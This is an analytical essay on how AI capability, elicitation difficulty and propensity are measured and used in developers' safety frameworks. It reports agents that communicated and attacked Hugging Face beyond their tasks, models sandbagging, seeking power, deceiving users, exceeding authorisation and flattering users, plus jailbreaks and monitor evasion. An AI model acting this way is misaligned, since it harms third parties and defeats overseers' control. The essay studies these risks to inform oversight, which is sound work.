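But misbehaviour can itself add turns. Gemini 2.5 Pro often finished its assigned task and then started another from the list without being told to. This extra work could both get it flagged and lengthen the session, even if the assigned task was easy.

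A longer session also gives a model more chances to misbehave. If the short tasks averaged four turns and every turn carried the same risk, a rate of 1.0% in those tasks would imply about 4.4% over 18 turns. If they averaged two turns, it would imply about 8.6%, almost exactly the 8.7% the researchers found. The higher rate therefore doesn't show that models become more inclined to seek power as a task goes on.

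Differences between models could also explain part of the association. Gemini 2.5 Pro accounted for about 24 of the 51 flags, and only it and GPT-5.2 showed a significant correlation on their own. Azarm and colleagues suggest that Gemini's correlation may be due to hallucination, since the model invented requirements for tasks it had not received and then acted on those requirements. To test the effect of difficulty properly, they would need to make harder and easier versions of the same task in advance, give every model the same number of turns, and compare the risk per turn.

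Skill can also be mistaken for misconduct. The researchers sometimes interrupted a model with a security alert telling it to abandon its task. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of these alerts, mostly on the grounds that they came as user messages and might be from an impostor. The alerts carried the right code, but the researchers had to send them as user messages because they could not send Claude a system message mid-conversation. They recorded the refusals as resistance to a change of goal, separately from power-seeking, although suspicion of impostors is often useful in an administrator.

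A more capable model may also be better at hiding what it does. If a model's inclination to do harm stays the same as it becomes more capable, its measured harmlessness could fall because its harmful actions work better, or rise because it deceives testers better. *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations* treats the net effect as unknown. METR was reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt and that OpenAI had caught and reported it, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehaviour. METR might worry more if a future model showed far fewer faults, because the model could have learned to avoid detection.

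### A searched-for case reported as typical

A red-teamer who tries a thousand prompts will report the one that worked. Suppose that this prompt makes a model misbehave in 90% of runs and the other 999 never do. It is true that the model misbehaves "up to 90% of the time", but the average over all the prompts is 0.09%. Even that average would not measure the model's propensity unless the prompts resembled real use.

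*SysAdmin* shows how large the difference between instructed and uninstructed behaviour can be. As a positive control, the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire additional privileges, expand its work beyond the assigned tasks and persist when told to stop. The judge flagged power-seeking in all 40 of these runs. Without these instructions, it flagged 1.8% of tasks across all the models. A run contains ten tasks, so if flags were independent, about 17% of ordinary runs would contain at least one. The control shows that the judge can recognise blatant power-seeking, but the instructions produced the 100% rate.

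The same caution applies to sandbagging. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that models underperformed more when researchers used adversarial methods to make them more aware of being tested. This is evidence that prompts can induce sandbagging, but not that models usually sandbag. On programming tasks, the models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they intended to underperform, then produced correct code. Counting such statements would have overestimated the drop in their scores.

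Testers can reduce the confusion by recording how many prompts they tried and how they chose among them. They can also base claims about propensity only on situations that were not chosen because they produced the behaviour.

### The Hugging Face incident

A capability test accidentally revealed a propensity in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI was running a hacking benchmark without the filters its products use, to estimate the models' maximum capability (OpenAI, 2026). According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside the scope of their tasks. Most were copies of an internal research model, and about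 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR believes neither was a helpful-only model.

The attack is evidence about propensity because nobody at OpenAI asked for it. The instructions allowed each agent to use only one specified weakness in its target. But the test gave the agents unusual reasons to break the rules. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets are impossible to break into in the intended way, and METR found that an impossible task led agents to search widely for ways to cheat. Once the agents were in contact, they also received requests from one another, which they may have treated as instructions.

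No single percentage from the incident measures the agents' propensity in ordinary use. The 700 attackers were about 58% of the agents that communicated, but only a few per cent of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. Of the 533 agents that had already been in contact for some hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined. The attackers were also reading each other's messages, so their decisions were not independent, and the incident is statistically closer to one event than to 700.

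After separate incidents in outside evaluators' tests, OpenAI said that the conditions "did not reflect ordinary deployment". The same objection is reasonable here if the attack is used to predict how the public product will behave, because METR thinks the missing filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. The objection is weaker against the claim that the models were willing to attack, because the lack of filters doesn't explain why the agents chose to do so. METR did not investigate whether the attack was part of a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

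A model's propensities may also have affected the investigation. METR had more than a thousand very long transcripts to examine and delegated much of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. METR noticed no lies but could not rule out that the model had misled it. Using a judge model with no connection to the agents would reduce this risk, as would more human checking.

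### Changing one thing at a time

Testers can separate these influences by keeping the task and scoring fixed while varying refusal training, prompting effort and incentive independently. The table below gives an invented example for the attack on a simulated company network. One version of the model is helpful-only and the other has the public version's refusal training. Filters are off for both so that they don't affect the comparison.

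The agent receives a routine job with no mention of an attack, a plain request for the attack, or a prompt that an expert spent 40 hours developing. In half of the runs, it also has an incentive to copy the customer records, because doing so would help it meet a deadline. The testers do 1,000 fresh runs in each of the twelve conditions. The percentages show how often the agent completes the attack.

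| Version | Prompting | No incentive | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | Routine job | 0.1% | 6% |
| Helpful-only | Plain request | 55% | 56% |
| Helpful-only | Expert's prompt | 80% | 80% |
| Public | Routine job | 0.1% | 2% |
| Public | Plain request | 1% | 2.5% |
| Public | Expert's prompt | 78% | 79% |

The 80% score is the best estimate of capability. To check for sandbagging, the testers could train the helpful-only version on one correct demonstration and test it again. If its score rose to 95%, they would use that as the new estimate, although the rise alone would not prove that the model had been sandbagging.

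Without an incentive, a plain request succeeds 55% of the time with the helpful-only version and 1% with the public version. The difference is the effect of refusal training on the success rate of someone who makes no special effort. The expert's prompt raises the helpful-only version's success rate from 55% to 80%, which is the gain from skilled prompting when the model already complies. It raises the public version's rate from 1% to 78%, so refusal training has made the ability harder to elicit but has hardly reduced it.

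The routine jobs show what the model does without being asked to attack. In the public version, the incentive raises the attack rate from 0.1% to 2%. In the helpful-only version, it raises the rate to 6%, so refusal training also restrains attacks that nobody requested. A developer who measured propensity on the helpful-only version would overstate the public version's rate with the incentive by a factor of three. If the testers had run only the helpful-only version with the incentive and the public version without it, they would have found a 60-fold difference and could not have told how much of it the incentive caused.

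To estimate propensity in deployment, the testers still need to know how common the incentive is. If the incentive arises in one ordinary session in a hundred, the public version's overall rate is 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 2%, or about 0.12%. If it arises in one session in ten, the rate is about 0.29%.

Testers need far more than 1,000 runs to detect changes in the rarest behaviours. Azarm and colleagues independently varied the prompt's threat of termination and its warning about review. With 700 tasks in each condition, their judge's rates correspond to 14 flags for power-seeking with neither, 7 with the threat alone, 15 with the warning alone and 15 with both. Chance could easily explain the difference of seven flags between the threat alone and neither. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, testers would need roughly 23,500 runs in each condition.

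## Which decision each quantity supports

A developer with results like those in the table still has to decide whether to publish the model's weights, whether to sell access to anyone or only to vetted customers, and whether to let the model act alone or have a person approve its actions. These decisions depend on different quantities, so a measurement that settles one may be irrelevant to another.

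### Matching quantities to decisions

Capability determines whether a model needs protections at all. If model A succeeds at an attack only 5% of the time when elicited as well as anyone could, and that rate is too low to do serious damage, the developer needn't worry much about how quickly a jailbreak works on A or how often A attempts an attack unprompted. This reasoning fails if better elicitation would raise the 5%, so a developer that wants to go without protections needs to elicit the model very thoroughly first.

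Capability should also determine how well the developer guards the weights. B's 40 hours protect only the public service, and its low rate of unprompted attacks applies only to the model as its developer trained it. B and C are equally useful to a thief who can retrain them. Publishing the weights gives everyone the same access as a thief, so before publishing them the developer needs to know what a skilled person could get from the model with further training.

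Elicitation difficulty helps in judging whether a hosted service's safeguards are good enough, but the answer also depends on the attacker. Needing forty hours of expert work might stop a lone criminal but not a state's hacking team. The hours also matter more if the provider watches for abuse. Suppose an attacker sends 50 queries an hour, and the provider notices one such query in a thousand and suspends the account. Someone who needs 40 hours to break B sends 2,000 queries and has about a 14% chance of finishing before a suspension. Someone who needs ten minutes to break C sends about eight and has a 99% chance. If the attacker can open a new account in a minute, suspension hardly slows him down, so the provider also has to check who its customers are.

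Those checks let a developer give different people different access. A security company that tests its clients' networks has good reasons to ask for a working attack, and the developer may want that company to get one easily. The developer needs high elicitation difficulty only for people it can't vet. With vetted customers, the main remaining risks of misuse are stolen accounts and dishonest employees.

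Propensity helps a developer decide how much a system may do without supervision. Suppose the developer has reviewers approve every command that touches a network, and they stop 95% of attacks. With ten million sessions a day, D would still complete about 500 unprompted attacks a day, while B would complete one every 20 days. The developer could cut D off from networks, which would make it less useful, or retrain it before release. Screening customers wouldn't prevent these attacks, because D attacks people even when its user means no harm.

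A propensity estimate applies only to the settings it covers. A model that behaves well in conversation may behave differently when it runs for days with access to a company's email, so a developer should measure propensity again before giving the model more tools or time.

Developers sometimes argue that a system is safe by making a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* distinguishes three kinds of argument that safety cases usually rely on. An inability argument is that the model can't cause the harm, which depends on its capability. An alignment argument is that the model is unlikely to try, which depends on its propensity. A control argument is that protections would prevent the harm even if the model were able to cause it. Elicitation difficulty is evidence for a control argument when the threat is a human attacker.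 When the threat is the model itself, the developer instead has to test whether the model could get past its monitors and out of its restricted environment.

### What the developers' frameworks require

Twelve AI companies have published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It sets two thresholds for each area, High and Critical. OpenAI must have strong safeguards before it deploys a model at the High level, which means the model would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm. If a model reaches the Critical level, where it could create a new kind of threat, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

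Under the framework, tests should approximate "the full capability that the adversary contemplated by our threat model could extract", so testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best available scaffolds, and fine-tune it if OpenAI plans to release the weights. In Redwood Research's terms, this is human-bounding elicitation. OpenAI treats any single result as a lower bound because elicitation methods keep improving.

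Once a model crosses a capability threshold, elicitation difficulty and propensity become relevant too. OpenAI lists claims it might have to support about malicious users and others about a misaligned model. It might argue that malicious users can't get past the model's refusals, that monitoring would catch them in time, or that the people with access won't cause the harm. The first of these is a claim about elicitation difficulty. For a misaligned model, OpenAI might argue that the model reliably follows instructions and human values, which is a claim about propensity. It might also argue that the model can't act autonomously, or that oversight and restricted permissions would stop it.

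Evidence of a propensity rarely triggers anything by itself under this framework. OpenAI includes sandbagging and undermining safeguards in its research categories, which it studies without setting thresholds, and describes each as an "ability and propensity". If a model is found to undermine its safeguards, OpenAI suggests making the case for those safeguards robust to that behaviour, but only if the model already has High or Critical capability in a tracked area.

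Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also starts from capability. Its 2025 versions define critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk without further protections. Even for deceptive alignment, in which a model works against its developer while seeming to cooperate, the criterion is ability, specifically whether the model can reason well enough about its situation to undermine human control.

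Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally paired capability thresholds with required levels of protection. Version 3.0, in force since February 2026, relies on safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards. A risk report can cover capability, safeguards and propensity together, but outsiders will find it harder to predict how the company will respond to any one result.

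The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats propensity and capability more equally, listing them separately as possible sources of systemic risk. The propensities it lists include tendencies to seek power and to collude with other AI systems. Romero and colleagues cite the Code as a reason to consider propensities when explaining and predicting how AI systems behave. Developers can sign the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must give the EU AI Office a framework that meets its criteria.

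In California, large developers must publish a framework and can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. A company that promises only to watch for worrying tendencies would be hard to catch breaking that promise.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to relate its practices to these laws, but it still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", and that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

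OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) goes further towards pairing propensity with autonomy. A model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. During training, when OpenAI is less sure how a model will behave, it relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, and keeps the model off the live internet. As a model gets wider access, more depends on its alignment and on controls in the surrounding system.

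### GPT-6 Astra: restricted because of what it can do

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The assessment was preliminary, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Without waiting for tests to confirm the capability, OpenAI paused any work with the model that did not meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and better protection of the weights.

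OpenAI confirmed on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two days later, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that users could have it review code for security but not create exploits, and that trusted users in OpenAI's Daybreak programme would eventually get access to more advanced work.

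Capability clearly drove the Critical rating and the extra security during development. It doesn't explain why some customers will get functions that others won't, since everyone uses the same model. That decision depends on how far OpenAI trusts each group and how hard it would be for the other customers to bypass the restrictions. OpenAI strengthened the model's protections against harmful cyber actions before launch, but public launch accounts don't quantify the effort needed to defeat them with a figure such as AISI's expert hours.

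It is also unclear how the release fits OpenAI's own rules. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model with Critical cyber capability until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before it had such a model. It paused a two-week stretch of reinforcement learning on its latest models, and its largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August, but some Astra training and testing continued under the new controls. OpenAI may have regarded those controls as the Critical standard, but on 18 August it still said it would revise the framework in the future.

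Propensity had a smaller part in the published reasoning. OpenAI increased supervision, but set the level by capability. Its monitoring system checks a model's internal activity at every token and passes suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI required this whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol was trained or evaluated with tools. For Astra, it extended the requirement to every use of the model with tools. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computation as the activity it covers.

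If a developer doesn't trust its estimate of propensity, it is reasonable to set the level of supervision by capability, because a more capable model could do more damage if the estimate is wrong. But capability can't distinguish C from D. AISI found that Astra attacked out-of-scope targets more often than its predecessor in simulations. This finding became public only on 28 September, and it is unclear whether OpenAI knew of it when it decided to release Astra.

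The evidence about Astra's tendencies also changed after launch. On 22 September, OpenAI (2026) added results from updated alignment tests to the model's system card, the document that describes its safety testing. A week later it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra. These agents may have the same capability as the chat product, but they act for longer and in different situations, so a propensity estimate from ordinary chats wouldn't apply to them.

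### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos: one model, two sets of safeguards

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic declined to release Claude Mythos to the public because, according to KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns*, the model was too good at finding dormant software bugs. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* adds that approved organisations could still use it. Several months later, Anthropic made a version available to everyone. Since June, the same underlying model has been called Claude Fable for public use and Claude Mythos for restricted use, with different safeguards for each.

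Capability explains why Anthropic was cautious. In its June system card for Fable and Mythos, the company judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", although it concluded that the model did not cross its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Capability can't explain why access to the two products differs, because they share a model. Fable's wider release makes sense only if its safeguards make the dangerous abilities hard enough to elicit, or if the people who can use Mythos are much less likely to misuse those abilities.

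FAR.AI's limited search found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, which is some independent evidence for the first condition. That result came after the release, so it can't have been one of Anthropic's reasons for releasing the model. It is unclear how much resistance Anthropic required before release. Anthropic may have used the delay of several months to build better filters, or the delay may have given defenders time to fix the flaws that Mythos could find. News accounts of the release don't settle which mattered more.

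Having two versions protects less against harm that the model initiates itself. A vetted bank is unlikely to ask for an attack on a hospital, but vetting the bank doesn't change what the model might do during a long task on the bank's systems. If Mythos also has weaker filters than Fable, they will stop fewer of its harmful actions, whether a user requested them or the model initiated them. Anthropic would therefore need to measure the propensity of both versions in the settings where customers use them.

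### GPT-6.1 Astra: held back because of what it tends to do

OpenAI announced on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). The model also fell short in how it told users what work it had done. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that it was more prone than earlier models to deception and to exceeding what a task allowed.

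Propensity best explains OpenAI's decision to stop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had released the first Astra at the Critical cyber level less than a month before, so a high capability rating alone was not enough to stop a release. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, which relays the Wall Street Journal's report, says the model had become better at complex tasks but worse at keeping to users' limits. It could continue a task without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools or services when this might be unsafe.

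The model's greater ability may have been part of the problem. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and preventing "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. Like the tendencies in the band model, persistence can be too weak or too strong, so training a model to try harder may also make it more likely to go past a limit.

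The public statements leave out most of what is needed to check the decision, including the rates of deception or unauthorised action, the number of runs, and the rates that would have been acceptable. Without these, an outsider can't tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra was slightly worse than its predecessor or many times worse, or whether its failures came from realistic tasks or from tests designed to provoke them.

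The length of the delay is uncertain too. Digital Trends reported that OpenAI was still refining the underlying model, and in November OpenAI listed GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of holding back a model that needs more time to meet the company's safety standards. ITPro notes that OpenAI didn't say whether it would keep testing the model internally. Most of the known incidents with OpenAI's agents have happened in its own evaluations rather than in customers' use, so cancelling a public release removes only part of the risk from a model with these tendencies. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

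Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. In KBC's report, Tony Cohn of the Alan Turing Institute similarly calls for monitoring by independent, government-approved regulators. A regulator would need at least the tests, the results and a threshold agreed beforehand, which is more than OpenAI has made public.

OpenAI's later documents at least show which behaviours it tests for. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October for GPT-6.1 Terra, has separate headings for robustness and alignment, which keeps elicitation difficulty separate from propensity. The robustness tests cover jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads. The alignment tests cover whether the model respects warnings, avoids deceiving users and leaves alone a tempting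 but forbidden target during hard hacking problems. Two of these tests check for behaviour similar to the faults that OpenAI found in GPT-6.1 Astra.

### An open-weight release with separate sections

The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), by safety teams at Meta, has separate sections on capability and propensity. Code World Model is a 32-billion-parameter model that specialises in writing and reasoning about code, and anyone can download its weights. The teams compared it with three open models already available to see whether releasing it would add to the existing danger.

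| Model | Hacking exercises solved, of 40 | Virology troubleshooting | Honesty under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7 | 27.3% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10 | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 11 | 40.7% | 87.3% |
| Code World Model | 10 | 23.8% | 44.8% |

Each model had ten attempts at each hacking exercise and passed if any attempt succeeded. None of the four models could fully break into any of ten more realistic practice machines, even though the testers told them which weaknesses were present and gave them the answer to any step they failed. Code World Model did no better than the other models on most tests, and Meta concluded that releasing it would not add to the existing risk.

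The honesty column comes from MASK, a test with 1,000 scenarios that push a model to contradict what it believes. The score leaves out cases where testers could not establish what the model believed, and it counts refusing to answer as honest. The figure for Code World Model covers only its final answers. Including the model's visible reasoning raises the figure to 55.5%, because the model sometimes states the truth in its reasoning but not in its answer.

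Code World Model was about as honest as two of the models it was compared with and far less honest than gpt-oss-120b. This did not prevent its release, and the report doesn't give a score that would have. The teams also tested for power-seeking and resistance to correction, but left out the results because they considered the research "too nascent for meaningful interpretation". They write that nothing in these results was concerning, but readers can't use that claim because the report gives neither the tests nor the numbers.

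Capability was the right quantity for this decision because anyone who downloads the model can change its tendencies. The teams raised its honesty from 44.8% to 56.8% just by telling it to reason through conflicts between its instructions and its knowledge. Another user could leave out that prompt or train the model to lie. The honesty score is mainly useful to businesses that plan to run the model as Meta supplies it.

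That makes it more important for the capability tests to cover what a downloader could do. Meta did not test malicious fine-tuning because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. This assumption is weak for open weights, because one expert can retrain the model and share the result with everyone else. OpenAI's framework gives fine-tuning as its example of how testers should adapt to a release of weights, and Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss this way.

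The effect of this omission is uncertain. Much of the gain in the gpt-oss study came from removing refusals, and the Meta teams saw few refusals in their chemistry and biology tests. In some hacking tests, however, models described the steps of an attack in general terms without carrying them out, which the teams thought might be an effect of safety training. The teams also gave the models only basic tools. The omission and the basic tools could both have hidden some of Code World Model's ability, though they could equally have lowered the scores of the models it was compared with. Meta plans to include malicious fine-tuning in future tests.

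### Whether propensity should trigger protections

Critics object that frameworks triggered by capability give too little attention to what models tend to do. Under such a framework, C and D in the invented example would need the same protections, although they differ only in propensity. A less capable model might get no scrutiny of its tendencies, even if it routinely deleted its users' files.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 post on the blog AI Lab Watch, calls the framework clearly better than the previous one, partly because it covers misaligned models used inside the company, but "totally inadequate, especially for misalignment risks". It says that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. This is true of the framework's main table, where a High rating in biology requires protection only against misuse and theft, and a High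 rating in self-improvement only against theft. In the section on long-range autonomy, OpenAI also suggests requiring a report on misalignment safeguards for a model with High capability in any category, but only as a potential response.

Other companies share this weakness. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the twelve companies' frameworks in 2025 and found that their measures against loss of control were far less developed than those against misuse. Companies typically described open research questions instead of listing protections. Every company also scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and a propensity threshold would require that definition.

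Defenders of capability triggers can reply that nobody measures propensity well enough to base a rule on it. OpenAI tracks only risks for which it can build tests that closely follow the potential for harm. Measured rates of misbehaviour don't yet meet that standard, because they can change with small details, such as the tool names in *PropensityBench*, and with whether the model recognises the test. A verified capability is more durable evidence. A developer also doesn't need a propensity estimate if it prepares as if a capable model were misaligned, as Shevlane and colleagues recommend.

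This reply is a good reason not to relax protections on the basis of a low propensity score, but a much weaker reason to ignore a high one, since tests are better at finding a behaviour than at ruling it out. A framework could tighten restrictions after a high score and leave them unchanged after a low one. OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra roughly followed this pattern, although it did not rely on a published threshold.

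A developer could apply a rule of this kind without an accurate estimate of how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. It could run the new model and its predecessor through the same scenarios and hold back the new one if it misbehaved much more often. It would need about 1,140 independent runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4%, which a large company could afford. The comparison would still be misleading if the new model were better at recognising the scenarios as tests, or if the developer had trained it on them. An outside body could reduce the risk of such training by keeping the scenarios secret and running the tests itself.

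Such a trigger could also produce false alarms, either because a judge model makes mistakes or because the new model is merely more persistent. A false alarm delays a useful product, which may tempt a developer to run fewer tests or choose gentler ones. The rule would therefore have to set the number of runs and the scoring method before anyone sees the results, and require people to check the flagged cases before the developer cancels a release.

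## How the severity of the harm changes which quantity matters most

A developer that might hold back a model for misbehaving too often has to decide how often is too often. The answer depends on how much harm each event does and how much people use the system. The expected harm in a year is

H = N × p × s,

where N is the number of uses, p is the chance that a single use leads to a harmful event, and s is the severity of each event. If at most K events a year are tolerable, p has to stay below K/N.

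Suppose a system is used a billion times a year. If the harm is mild enough that 1,000 events a year would be tolerable, the rate must stay below one in a million uses. By the rule of three, about three million trials without an event can support that claim. If the harm is so severe that only one event a century is tolerable, the rate must stay below one in 10¹¹. Testers would then need about 3 × 10¹¹ trials without an event, equal to 300 years of use. At one cent a trial, the first test would cost $30,000 and the second $3 billion.

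These numbers depend on volume as well as severity. If the system did only a thousand jobs a year, one event a century would mean a rate of one in 100,000, and 300,000 clean trials would be enough.

Severity also raises the standard of evidence. In Kaur's analysis, a regulator should allow a release only when the odds that the model is unsafe are below 1/L, where L is the loss from releasing an unsafe model divided by the loss from an unnecessary delay. If L is 100 and the odds start out even, a test that finds no harmful responses has to cut them a hundredfold. That takes 915 prompts for a tolerable harm rate of 1% and 92,097 for a rate of 0.01%. Raising L to 10,000 would only double these numbers, so testing can't rule out catastrophic harms mainly because their tolerable rate is so low.

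Aviation regulators set stricter probability limits for more severe failures. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, a catastrophic failure must be so improbable that nobody expects one during the operating life of all aircraft of that type, while milder failures may be more common. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, European rules for some vertical take-off aircraft limit the probability of catastrophic failures to 10⁻⁹ and of minor ones to 10⁻³.

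Testing alone can't show that software meets the stricter figure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take about 114 years on average. Aircraft designers therefore also assume that any single part may fail, however unlikely, and make sure that no single failure is catastrophic. The FAA intends its numbers to supplement engineering judgement.

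When harms are frequent and mild, testers can measure propensity, and it should be the main basis for the decision. A measured rate isn't a sufficient basis for decisions about catastrophic harms, so the developer has to rely on limits to what the model can do or on the resources an attacker would need.

### A mild harm that happened often

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

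The most important quantity was how often the model flattered users unasked, and OpenAI's pre-release checks did not test for this. Measuring capability or elicitation difficulty would not have helped, since any chatbot can flatter and a user who wants flattery only has to ask. The test need not have been large. About 435 conversations with each version would have given an 80% chance of detecting a rise in sycophantic answers from 5% to 10% of suitable conversations.

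OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. People often like flattery, so their approval was a poor test for it. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal, which probably made the model more agreeable. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the other results were good, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since promised to block releases over behavioural problems even when the only evidence is a proxy measurement or a tester's judgement.

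Some of the harm was more serious. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes the model giving affirmations about hunger to a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for them. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* puts ChatGPT's active users at 500 million at the time. If one in 100,000 of them had a similar exchange, 5,000 people would have been affected. Testers should therefore set separate tolerable rates for praising a bad poem and for encouraging someone to starve, even though both are sycophancy.

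### The four models under both kinds of harm

The verdict on models A to D depends on which quantity is used. Suppose first that their figures describe a mild harm, such as needlessly deleting a file, in a system with a billion uses a year. B and C would cause about 100 events a year, well within the limit of 1,000, while D would cause a million. The developer could reject D after a few thousand sessions. Approving B would take three million sessions, and because B misbehaves occasionally, those sessions would have a 26% chance of including at least one event.

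Model A looked safest in the capability tests, but its low score isn't enough here. Its 5% success rate under the best elicitation shows only that it causes at most 50 million events a year, so the developer would have to measure A's propensity as well as the other models'.

Now suppose the figures describe writing a workable plan for a biological attack that could kill large numbers of people. The expected number of catastrophes a year can be estimated by multiplying the number of people who try each year, their chance of getting a workable plan and the chance that a plan leads to a catastrophe. The average over ordinary sessions is less relevant here because an attacker chooses his requests. Assume 1,000 people a year would try if getting a plan took ten minutes, but only ten if it took 40 hours of expert work. Assume also that one plan in 10,000 leads to a catastrophe, and that as many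 people try with A as with C.

| Invented model | Mild events per year | Average time between catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| A | up to 50 million | 200 years |
| B | 100 | 1,250 years |
| C | 100 | 12.5 years |
| D | 1,000,000 | 12.5 years |

If the limit is one catastrophe a century, A passes because of its low capability and B because of its high elicitation difficulty. C and D fail equally, although D is ten thousand times more likely to cause harm unprompted.

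Neither pass is secure. If one plan in 1,000 led to a catastrophe, A would cause one every 20 years and B one every 125 years. A's result also depends on the attacker being unable to tell a workable plan from a bad one. If he could, 59 attempts would give him a 95% chance of at least one workable plan. B's result depends on nobody publishing a jailbreak.

### How expert panels turn test results into probabilities

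The one in 10,000 above is invented. A developer would need some basis for a real figure, and researchers have started to ask panels of experts for estimates. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) covers one step in an attack on a large company: criminals who have already got in by phishing develop and install malware. An earlier study had put their chance of success without a language model at 25%. The new panel estimated how that chance would change if the criminals used models of increasing ability.

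The experts met online for two hours and worked in two groups. They considered five challenges from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises that records the fastest human team's solving time for each one. The times for these five ranged from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each challenge, the experts imagined a model that could solve it but nothing harder, and estimated the criminals' chance of success with that model's help. They then discussed and revised their estimates.

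The panel put the chance at 30% to 35% with the models available at the time, such as OpenAI's o1, and at 40% to 65% with a model that could solve all of Cybench. Much of the latter range came from a disagreement between the groups. One thought that many criminals lack technical skill and would gain a lot from such a model, while the other thought that hacking puzzles are too tidy to show much about real malware, which involves many interconnected problems. For the fourth challenge, the first group's published final estimates were between 55% and 60%, and the second group's were both 33%. More puzzles of the same kind would not settle this disagreement, and Murray and colleagues recommend tests that are closer to the real task.

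The panel was also very small. Seven experts answered every question, and the researchers excluded two for misunderstanding it. Some participants felt drawn to raise their estimate with each challenge because the challenges came in order of difficulty.

The experts also had to assume that the criminals could use the model's abilities, whether through a jailbreak or stolen weights. The calculation therefore has to account for elicitation difficulty separately. If a model would raise the criminals' chance of success from 25% to 50%, but they had only a 20% chance of getting past its safeguards, their overall chance would rise to 30%.

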